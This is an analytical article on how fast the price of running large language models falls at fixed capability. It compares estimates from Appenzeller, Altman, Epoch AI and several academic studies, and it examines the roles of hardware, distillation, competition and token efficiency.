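# Why the price of running large language models falls so fast, and whether an experience curve explains it

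## The claim that a given level of AI gets ten times cheaper each year

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, have become much cheaper to use since OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to the public in 2021. A common rule of thumb is that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of ten each year. Two blog posts made the rule well known. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller (2024) compared three years of prices and concluded that for equal performance "the cost is decreasing by 10x every year". Three months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". Both posts use "cost" for what their evidence shows are prices, and there are several different prices it could refer to.

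### How providers charge

The tenfold claim concerns only inference, which is any use of a model after it has been trained. A company trains a model once, by processing a body of data on a very large number of chips for weeks or months. In a March 2026 talk (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*), Altman compared training to a person's 22 years of education and inference to the moment when the educated adult answers a physics question.

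Developers who build on a model pay by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. A thousand tokens is about 750 words, according to OpenAI's *Language models*, a price list from the time of GPT-4's launch in March 2023. At launch, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand tokens of input (the text a customer sends) and $0.06 per thousand tokens of output (the text the model writes). Providers now quote prices per million tokens, and in those units GPT-4 cost $30 for input and $60 for output.

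Output costs more than input because a model reads a whole prompt in a single pass but writes its answer one token at a time, as *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) explains. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which increases the number of tokens billed.

Cached input is the cheapest kind. When a request begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier calculations for that text. OpenAI introduced a 50 percent discount on cached input in *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024). By November 2026 the discount had reached 95 percent on some models. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cached input. Saving text to the cache for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price. In OpenAI's example, ten requests share the same opening text.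 At a 90 percent discount, one write and nine reads cost 2.15 times the price of processing that text once, compared with ten times without caching.

To compare models, analysts usually fold input and output into one blended price, on the assumption that customers send three tokens for each one they receive. For GPT-4 at launch:

(3 × $30 + 1 × $60) ÷ 4 = $37.50 per million tokens

The same formula puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $16. A simple average of input and output prices, which Appenzeller used, would give $45 and $24. The 3:1 ratio is a convention, and it ignores caching. A customer who drew 90 percent of Astra's input from the cache would pay a blended price of about $10.90, excluding the charge for writing to the cache. Because the discount for cached input has grown since 2024, blended prices understate how much costs have fallen for customers who repeatedly resend the same material.

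### Four prices that are easy to confuse

A model's list price, the price its provider advertises, often never changes. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page still listed $30 and $60 in 2026. Demirer and Fradkin's team studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, and found that most closed models, which only the developer and its partners may offer, stay at their launch price. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9 percent of weekly observations, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models, whose published parameters let any company run them. One exception among closed models is GPT-3, whose price fell from $60 to $20 in September 2022, according to the research group Epoch AI.

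Demirer and colleagues found that models matching the best of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper, while the average price customers paid per token (total spending divided by tokens bought) stayed roughly constant. This was because customers had moved to better models, and the best models remain expensive. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs a blended $16 five years later, so the price of OpenAI's top model has fallen less than fourfold.

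The tenfold claim is about the fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price at which any model on sale reaches a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). This price can fall sharply without any provider changing what it charges, because a new, cheaper model only has to match an older one's score. This happened with GPT-4, whose own price stayed the same while cheaper models matched its abilities.

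The cost per task is the total price of the tokens a model uses to complete it. A model with cheap tokens can still be more expensive if it uses many of them, which is why Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its comparison of per-token prices. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, argues in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that customers should look at "the cost of a successful outcome", which includes retries, errors and human oversight. In Friar's example, better handling of earlier reasoning and context raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a public set of ARC-AGI-3 tasks from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output tokens by a factor of six, a saving that did not depend on the price per token.

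A customer's total bill also depends on how many tokens they use, and usage has grown enormously. OpenAI's heaviest user now uses about 100 billion tokens a month, up from 100,000 for the top user a little over six years earlier, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). At Astra's blended list price, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.6 million. Altman said that customers never used to bring up cost, but that it was now "all of a sudden a huge issue".

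All of these are prices, and a price is serving cost (what the provider spends to produce the tokens) plus a margin. The two can change independently. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80 percent. Friar reported in the same week that engineering work had lowered the company's serving costs by 20 percent. That saving is too small to account for the whole price cut, so the rest came from other savings or from the margin, and outsiders cannot tell which. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* argues that where many firms compete, prices should approach the cost of serving one more request, which would make price a partial guide to cost. This argument applies best to open-weight models, which dozens of companies host, and less well to closed models. Providers may also hold prices down on purpose. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*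 interprets current pricing as a sign that providers are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit.

### Appenzeller's "LLMflation"

Appenzeller measured ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from school mathematics to professional law, on which random guessing earns 25 percent. Appenzeller then used old price lists from the Internet Archive to find, for each month, the cheapest model that reached a chosen score. The search covered models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta's open-weight Llama models as sold by independent hosts.

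The series for a score of 42 begins with GPT-3, which in November 2021 was the only model to reach that level and cost $60 per million tokens. It ends three years later with Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model that the host Together.ai sold for $0.06 per million tokens. The price therefore fell 1,000-fold, or tenfold a year. The rapid fall does not depend on the high opening price, since counting from GPT-3's later price of $20 gives about fourteenfold a year. Appenzeller calculated that a GPT-3-class model could process a year of speech from a person who talked for ten hours every day for about $2, compared with around $2,000 at the 2021 price.

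Appenzeller found that the price of reaching a score of 83, roughly the level of GPT-4, fell 62-fold in the 20 months from March 2023. A fall of F over m months equals a yearly fall of F to the power 12/m, which here is about twelvefold, close to the rule's tenfold. But the result depends a good deal on the threshold. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini scored 82, one point too low to count. With a threshold of 82, the price would have fallen at least 120-fold, or about eighteenfold a year.

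Appenzeller calls the method "far from perfect". Developers can train a model on MMLU questions, by accident or on purpose, which raises its score without making it more useful. Some of the published scores come from tests in which the model first saw several worked examples. The search may also have missed cheaper models. Appenzeller writes that the fall in price has several causes, that some of them may run out, and that the "rate may slow down". Appenzeller also notes that the best models had not become cheaper, since OpenAI's best model at the time, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch.

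a16z has a stake in the subject because it invests in AI companies, and its post ends with an appeal to founders who might build on cheap models. The prices are public and easy to check, so any bias would have to come from the choice of benchmark and thresholds.

### Altman's example

Altman supports the tenfold rule with a single case: between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, "the price per token dropped about 150x". List prices fell much less. In Epoch AI's table, the blended price drops fivefold, from $37.50 for GPT-4 to $7.50 for GPT-4o in May 2024. Even with the cheaper version of GPT-4o from that August, the drop is less than ninefold.

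The figure does fit GPT-4o mini, which came out in July 2024. Epoch lists it at $0.26, and GPT-4's price was about 144 times as high. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) gives prices of $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output. GPT-4's were 200 and 100 times as high, which averages to 150. Altman very probably meant GPT-4o mini.

Even with that correction, the example does not illustrate the rule. A 150-fold fall in 16 months is about 40-fold a year, while the fall to GPT-4o itself is about fourfold a year. It is also unclear whether ability stayed fixed. GPT-4o mini scored 82 on MMLU against GPT-4's 86, though it did better on a common coding test and in users' side-by-side ratings of chatbots. A stricter comparison would use a model that matched GPT-4's 86. By late May 2024 the cheapest in Epoch's table was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19, a 17-fold fall in 14 months, or about elevenfold a year.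 On that test and over that period, the price fell at close to the tenfold a year that Altman claimed.

Altman compares the rule with Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months. That is about 1.6-fold a year, or fourfold over three years, while a tenfold annual fall in price compounds to 1,000-fold over the same period. But Moore's law describes only chips, whereas the price of reaching a benchmark score also falls when developers find ways to get the same score from a smaller model.

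Later versions of the claim have grown bolder. In July 2025 Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that the cost of a unit of intelligence had fallen by more than ten times a year for five years, as reported by Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*. Taken literally, that is a 100,000-fold fall, which would bring GPT-3's $60 down to less than a tenth of a cent. The lowest price in Epoch's table, which runs to February 2025, is seven cents. At the BlackRock event Altman said that getting the same answer to a hard problem had become about 1,000 times cheaper between o1 and GPT-5.4, over 16 months or perhaps somewhat longer. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, spoke of a 100-fold fall in 18 months for a state-of-the-art model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026). The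 Toulouse economists, by contrast, put the fall for GPT-4-class ability at around 90 percent in its first 16 months. Converted to yearly rates, the figures spread widely:

| Comparison | Total fall | Months | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller, MMLU score of 42 | 1,000-fold | 36 | 10-fold |
| Appenzeller, MMLU score of 83 | 62-fold | 20 | 12-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o, blended price | 5-fold | 14 | 4-fold |
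| GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini, blended price | 144-fold | 16 | 42-fold |
| Toulouse School of Economics, GPT-4 class | 10-fold | 16 | 6-fold |
| Taylor, state-of-the-art model | 100-fold | 18 | 22-fold |
| Altman, o1 to GPT-5.4, same answer | 1,000-fold | 16 | 180-fold |
| Moore's law as Altman quotes it | 2-fold | 18 | 1.6-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different quantities. Altman compares the cost per task of o1 and GPT-5.4, which includes savings from using fewer tokens as well as from lower token prices. Taylor's comparison uses the best model available at each date, so quality rose over the period. But even the rows for GPT-4-class ability range from fourfold to more than fortyfold, depending on which model is treated as GPT-4's equal. How fast does the price fall when the benchmark, the score and the period stay the same? Does it fall because of better chips, better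 models, thinner margins, or the experience that providers gain as they produce more tokens?

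## How fast prices have fallen, and why the estimates disagree

Several research groups have measured the price of a fixed level of capability more systematically than Appenzeller or Altman did. Their estimates of how fast it falls still range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Much of the disagreement comes from which models each study counts and how recently the first model reached the capability level being priced.

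### Epoch AI's price trends

In March 2025 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI used the same method to estimate how fast prices had fallen on six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and users' ratings of chatbots. For each benchmark they set a threshold at the score of a model, such as GPT-4, that had beaten all earlier ones. Going through the models in order of release, they kept each one that met the threshold at a lower price than any earlier model that met it. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these record-low prices against release date. A constant percentage fall makes a straight line on a log scale, so the slope gives the yearly rate of decline.

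Epoch's best-known example is GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. Six models set a record low price:

| Model | Release | Blended price per million tokens | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
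| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell 312-fold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to Phi 4, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch's fitted line gives 40-fold a year because it starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's. Nearly all of the fall came in the first 14 months, at about 130-fold a year, and the price hardly moved over the next seven, so neither annual figure describes the path very well.

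The threshold is also very low. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing earns 25 percent, and a model that guesses whenever it is unsure needs to know only about 11 percent of the answers to score 33 percent. Epoch puts the standard error of its GPQA scores at around three points. It had no score for the original GPT-4, so it used the score of a version released three months later. Claude 3 Haiku only just met the threshold. If it had scored one point lower, the record low price would have stayed at $6 until mid-April 2024, although the endpoint would have been the same.

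Across all the benchmarks and thresholds, Epoch found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a coding test, fell most slowly. The steepest trend, for matching GPT-4o on GPQA, rests on four models released within seven months, over which the price fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. Epoch's fitted line falls about 53-fold over that period, and the rate of 900-fold a year is roughly what the same pace would produce over twelve months.

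When Epoch dropped the data from before January 2024, the median rose from 50-fold to 200-fold. Epoch took this as a sign that prices had begun to fall faster, but warned that the fastest trends might not last. It also noted that developers seemed more likely since 2024 to use their knowledge of benchmarks in training. If so, some cheap models released since then matched GPT-4 on the tests but not in general, and the rise in the median overstates the acceleration.

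Epoch has since become more cautious about these results. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025 but gives no yearly rate. Two months later, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) described the original analysis as probably "unusually vulnerable" to contamination, meaning models may have seen the test questions in training.

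### The cost of running a whole benchmark

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running an entire benchmark, which let them include the reasoning models that Epoch had left out. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged for them at the time. The prices come from archived web pages and cover April 2024 to November 2025.

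Their regression relates the logarithm of this cost to the model's score and the date, so it estimates how much more a higher score costs and how quickly the cost of any given score falls. The main sample leaves out every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, on the grounds that a price-conscious customer would not choose it.

On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On a set of practice problems for AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, it fell 11.7-fold, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the estimate is 4.7-fold, but it is based on only 13 data points. Its interval is 0.7 to 32, and a factor below 1 means a rise, so costs may have stayed flat or risen. Gundlach and colleagues summarize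 the result as a fall of five- to tenfold a year. When they included the models they had excluded, the rates dropped to 3.8-fold on GPQA and 7-fold on AIME.

They give three reasons for finding a much slower fall in prices than Epoch did. They counted the extra tokens that recent models use, they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data begin later, which excludes any unusually fast fall in the technology's first years.

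Epoch had already partly answered the first of these. It estimated six trends in the cost of running a benchmark and found them similar to the trends in price per token. The largest gap was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA, where the cost fell 200-fold a year and the price per token 400-fold. A later estimate for WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning coding tasks, also suggests that token counts are not the main cause of the disagreement. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the cost per task of reaching a given WeirdML score halved about every two months, a fall of about 65-fold a year. This is close to Epoch's median, although other reasonable fits range from 33-fold to almost 150-fold.

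The argument about dates is also weaker than it looks, because Epoch found its fastest falls after January 2024, a period that largely overlaps with the first year of Gundlach and colleagues' data. If early falls are unusually fast, their speed probably depends on how new a level of ability is rather than how new the industry is.

The choice of models affects the estimate. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues applied two methods to the token prices of open-weight models, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When they sorted models into bands by score and kept only the record-low prices in each, the price fell 7- to 28-fold a year, or about 12-fold on average. When they ran a regression on all the models with mid-range scores, it fell 3- to 4-fold a year. The lowest price at each level falls much faster than the typical price, and Epoch's method tracks only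 the lowest.

The estimated rate of decline also depends on the benchmark. In 2025, Erol and colleagues proposed a measure called cost-of-pass, the expected cost of getting one correct answer. It equals the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that the attempt succeeds, so a model that costs two cents per attempt and is right half the time has a cost-of-pass of four cents. According to Gundlach and colleagues, cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold a year on the MATH-500 mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold a year on the 2024 AIME.

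### Prices fall fastest when an ability is new

In September 2026 Epoch published *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which includes reasoning models and measures cost per question. It estimates the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That cost had fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, which compounds to 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics benchmarks and 7- to 10-fold on the games.

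The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those points, a new ability becomes about 37 times cheaper in its first year and about nine times cheaper in its second. Two careful studies of the same benchmark could then differ by a factor of four because one started a year later.

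Prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, which accounts for much of the disagreement. Epoch's 2025 method starts a new series whenever a model sets a record score, so every series begins with an expensive new model and includes the steepest part of the fall. Some series, like the one behind the 900-fold figure, cover only that part. Gundlach and colleagues fit a single rate to both new and old abilities. When they divided GPQA scores into bands, the cost of reaching the highest band fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Models first reached the highest scores during the study, whereas GPT-4's score of 33 percent was already available for $0.50 per million tokens when the data begin.

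Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium for it until competitors catch up. Their most striking example comes from this early phase. In January 2025 a 75 percent score on GPQA cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004. That is a 725-fold drop, or roughly 80-fold a year, six times their average rate. (The post calls the first model o3, but the release date it gives is that of o3-mini, a smaller model.)

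Costs have fallen partly because newer models need fewer tokens for the same task. A February 2026 Epoch AI article compared two OpenAI models that each scored about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini, set to reason at length, used about 43 million output tokens. In December 2025, GPT-5.2, set to reason briefly, used about 5 million. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so comparing token prices alone would have shown a rise, but the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

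From this and similar cases, Epoch estimated an overall fall of "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. It added that the fall might slow, since models below some size probably can't do complex work, however well developers train them. It also warned that small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the measured fall would be faster than the real one.

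### Studies that find a much slower fall

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices fell by only about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. Zhu built a hedonic index, the kind of price index that economists use for computers, from 21,024 posted prices per token and a single scale of ability estimated from 64 benchmarks. The index estimates how much more a better model sells for, and then how the price of a model of constant ability changes from month to month.

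In Zhu's main estimate, a model one standard deviation more capable sold for about 75 percent more. Over the 18 months, the average model on sale improved by about one and a half standard deviations, while the average price rose slightly. The index converts that improvement into an equivalent price cut. When Zhu followed the same models from month to month, without adjusting for quality, prices fell just 7 percent a year.

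A hedonic index describes the whole market, including expensive models that few customers need, whereas the tenfold claim describes a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. But even the lowest price per token in Zhu's data fell only 1.6-fold a year among models above the median ability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold among those above the 75th percentile. The hedonic index shows no fall between January and July 2026.

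These figures are hard to reconcile with Roodman and Bye's 13-fold estimate. Zhu's main index covers only the price per token, so savings from using fewer tokens would explain some of the difference. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish that it had fallen. That attempt was too limited to test Epoch's result, because it used token counts taken once, in the summer of 2026, and covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data.

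Zhu's study also gives the best indication of how much contaminated benchmarks could matter. Ten benchmarks connect older and newer models on its scale of ability, and six of them showed signs that newer models had trained on their questions. Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it reduced the newer models' measured lead. As a result, the estimated fall in price shrank from 40 to 29 percent a year, and from 53 to 30 percent under another treatment of measurement error. Contamination affects Epoch's method differently, because a contaminated model can cross a threshold that it should have missed.

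Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, which means they fall about 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Du sorts models into tiers mainly by price, with economy models below $0.50 per million input tokens and mid-priced ones between $0.50 and $5, so the estimates don't track the price of a fixed level of capability. A model that offers last year's best performance for $0.30 joins the economy tier, and the estimates don't count its improvement in quality. The sorting is also inconsistent, since Du's example of a mid-priced series begins with GPT-4 at $30.

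Du separately reports that the cost of equal quality fell 99.3 percent between early 2023 and late 2025. That would be about a sixfold fall each year, in line with Gundlach and colleagues. But the productivity indexes Du reports for the same period multiply to only a ninefold gain, or 2.2-fold a year, so the 99.3 percent figure deserves little weight.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
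|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Lowest price per token at a fixed score | 2021–2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| WeirdML | Lowest cost per task at a fixed score | 2023–2025 | about 65-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run, adjusted for score | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Posted price per token, adjusted for ability | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold |
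| Du | Posted price per token within a price tier | 2020–2026 | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |

### The rising cost of the best performance

The best available score becomes more expensive even as any given score becomes cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This estimate is rough because only five to seven models per benchmark held the record during the period.

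The price of reaching a given benchmark score can fall while the cost of running the best model rises. Suppose it costs $10 to run a benchmark with the best model of one year. A year later, the price of inference has fallen tenfold, so the same score costs $1. But the new best model is larger and reasons for longer, so it does 100 times as much computation to get a slightly higher score. Running the benchmark with it costs $100, ten times what it cost with the best model a year before.

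A fixed-capability price leaves out this rise by definition. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, points out that a fixed score has a finite cost only for models that can reach it. The $100 score in the example had no price in the first year because no model could reach it. It enters the statistics only when the new model appears, as the high starting point of another steep fall.

Higher spending also explains some of the improvement in benchmark scores. Among the models in Gundlach and colleagues' main sample, GPQA scores improved about half as fast once the regression held the cost of the run constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Across all the models in the study, the average cost of running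 a benchmark stayed level or rose.

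## What lowered the price: hardware, better models, distillation and competition

A customer's cost per task depends on how many tokens the task takes, what those tokens cost to produce and how much the provider adds on top:

cost per task = tokens per task × (hourly hardware price ÷ tokens per hardware-hour) ÷ (1 − margin)

Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and produces 20 million tokens in that hour, so the serving cost is $1 per million tokens. At a margin of 50 percent, the provider charges $2 per million, and a task that takes 10,000 tokens costs the customer two cents. Doubling the server's output, halving the tokens the task takes, or cutting the margin to zero would each halve the price of the task. Because these effects multiply, all three together would cut the price eightfold, to a quarter of a cent.

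Appenzeller listed six causes of falling prices in 2024, and each fits into this formula:

| Cause | Term it changes |
|---|---|
| Better GPUs (the chips that run most models) | Hourly hardware price relative to tokens per hardware-hour |
| Quantization | Tokens per hardware-hour |
| Software optimization | Tokens per hardware-hour |
| Smaller models | Tokens per hardware-hour |
| Better instruction tuning | Tokens per hardware-hour, because a smaller model reaches the same score |
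| Open-weight models | Margin |

Nothing on the list reduces the number of tokens per task. Using fewer tokens became an important source of savings only after reasoning models spread, and developers now train models to do it. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes training the model for efficiency as well as success, so that it takes a more direct path through a task.

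### How providers get more from the same hardware

To write a token, a chip reads the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) from memory and does a little arithmetic with each, so a model with half as many parameters needs roughly half the work. Appenzeller pointed to a model with 1 billion parameters that outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier, mainly because its developer had trained it on far more text. The developer pays for the extra training once, and the smaller model then lowers the cost of every token.

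In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University estimated how quickly models shrink at equal performance. They defined a model's capability density as its effective size, meaning the size a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by its actual size. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. To estimate effective size, they trained a series of small reference models and fitted a curve relating size to benchmark scores. The latest version of the study, published in November 2025, covers 51 open-weight models. It finds that the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

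That is about 11-fold a year, which would more than account for a five- to tenfold fall in price if serving cost were proportional to size. But the law follows only the densest model at each date, and the gain may not extend to everything a model does. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models on factual recall. Under the Densing Law, models of a given size should have gained about 15 percentage points a year, but they gained between one and two, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper calls this a falsification of the law. A response, *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show*, disputes that conclusion, although it also considers the law "very suspect". It argues that the result shows only that models of a given size are not getting better on this test. Either way, a small new model can match a large old one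 at reasoning and still know fewer facts, and the price of reaching a given reasoning score does not reflect that loss.

Distillation is one way to improve a small model. A developer has a large "teacher" model write answers, often including its reasoning, and trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that distillation is the main reason the computation needed for a given quality of output keeps falling. As the largest models improve, the small models that learn from them also improve and reach scores that used to require a large model. On this account, cheap models depend on developers continuing to spend money on expensive ones.

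This does not contradict Xiao and colleagues' finding that distilled models usually have a lower density than the models they came from. A student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters can be less dense than the teacher and still beat other models of its own size, and the price depends on the comparison at equal size.

A mixture-of-experts model does less computation by using only some of its parameters for each token. Its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or 5.5 percent, for each token. The provider still has to keep all 671 billion in memory, so the design saves the most money when many customers share the hardware. In data from Gundlach and colleagues, mixture-of-experts models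 were often the best value at medium and high cost, while conventional models were the best value at the lowest cost. But the mixture-of-experts models tended to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the data a chip must read by three quarters, but may reduce accuracy. Appenzeller expected this step to raise performance at least fourfold.

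Speculative decoding speeds up text generation. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the larger main model checks them all in a single pass. When the predictions are right, that pass yields several tokens instead of one.

Caching saves the provider from processing the same opening text twice. Even a small change near the beginning invalidates the stored calculations for everything after it, so OpenAI's coding agent adds new material only at the end of a conversation.

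Savings of this kind have limits. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* points out that a chip cannot be more than 100 percent busy and a parameter cannot take up less than one bit. The post's guess is that optimization might speed up a hasty early implementation 20-fold and a more mature one perhaps threefold, but that such gains will not continue every year. The savings from smaller models and distillation have no equally obvious limit.

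Customers receive most of these gains through new models. Zhu found that half of the fall in quality-adjusted prices between January 2025 and July 2026 came in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the price index in February, and GPT-5 mini and nano in September. Better chips and serving software should make old models cheaper to run, but their list prices barely moved, so providers mostly kept any savings.

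### Dividing the fall among its causes

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in prices came from competition, hardware and algorithmic efficiency. They assumed that open-weight models sell at close to the cost of running them. If so, competition explains why prices fell faster in the market as a whole than among open-weight models.

On AIME, the price of a given score fell 11.7-fold a year across all models and 4.7-fold among open-weight ones, which leaves a factor of 2.5 for competition. They then divided the open-weight figure by 1.43, their estimate of the yearly gain from hardware, and attributed the remaining 3.3 to algorithmic efficiency. The same steps for GPQA Diamond give a similar result for algorithmic efficiency but a much smaller one for competition:

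| Yearly factor | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 2.5 | 1.15 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Total (the factors multiplied) | 11.7 | 5.3 |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about half of the fall in price on AIME and 70 percent on GPQA. These shares are uncertain because the 90 percent interval for open-weight models on AIME runs from 1.9 to 11.3 and overlaps widely with the interval for all models. The true factor for competition could therefore be far from 2.5.

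The split also depends on which models the analysis includes. The figures above come from the main sample, which excludes models the study judged poor value. With every model included, the price of a given GPQA score fell 3.8-fold a year overall but only 1.2-fold among open-weight models. Competition would then account for a factor of 3.1, and algorithmic efficiency would have changed by a factor of 0.85, a slight decline. Gundlach and colleagues prefer the narrower sample because many developers optimize for things other than benchmark scores per dollar, such as speed. That is reasonable, but it means their threefold gain describes the best-value models rather than the typical one.

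It is plausible that providers earn little margin on open-weight models, but this is hard to check. MIRI, which also uses the lowest price as a guide to cost, warns that even the cheapest providers may not be breaking even. Margins could also have shrunk during the study. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for customers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, and most of the newcomers hosted open-weight models. If their arrival reduced margins, some of the price decline that the decomposition attributes to algorithms came from competition.

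Closed models could differ from open ones in the opposite way. Demirer's team found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. If both cost the same to run and the open ones sold at cost, closed models would have margins of around 90 percent, which leaves a lot of room for competition to lower prices. But closed models may cost more to run, and their developers may have made unpublished efficiency gains. The decomposition would count any such gains as competition. Epoch AI took the price falls it measured as a sign of both more competition and large efficiency gains.

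The figure for hardware is the easiest to improve. Gundlach and colleagues took it from an Epoch AI estimate that includes the cost of the server around each chip. They read that estimate as a 30 percent yearly fall in cost, which gives a factor of 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7). But according to the title of Epoch's analysis, performance per dollar rises 30 percent a year, which is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 raises the estimate of algorithmic efficiency to about 3.6 on AIME and 3.5 on GPQA.

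More recently, however, Epoch AI estimated that the performance per dollar of all AI chips sold in each quarter rose 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. It rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Most of Gundlach and colleagues' data come from the faster period. Using a hardware factor of 2 would reduce their estimate of algorithmic efficiency to about 2.3 on both benchmarks. But providers also run many older chips, so their actual costs fell more slowly than those of new chips.

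Even this may understate how much new chips improve inference, which depends heavily on how fast chips can read memory and exchange data. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's list of recent findings, *Our latest work*.

In a rival decomposition, Du attributes about 104 percent of the fall in cost to a productivity residual and −0.9 percent to GPUs, and concludes that software and model design drove the decline. But a residual contains everything the other variables don't explain, which can include thinner profit margins. Du's finding that competition began to drive prices in May 2024 makes that more likely.

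Gundlach and colleagues also use "algorithmic" broadly, to cover better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. The label is accurate in that none of these is hardware. But distillation trains smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. If it accounts for most of the gain, the threefold figure does not measure how fast prices would fall if developers stopped building larger models.

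### The price cuts of 2026

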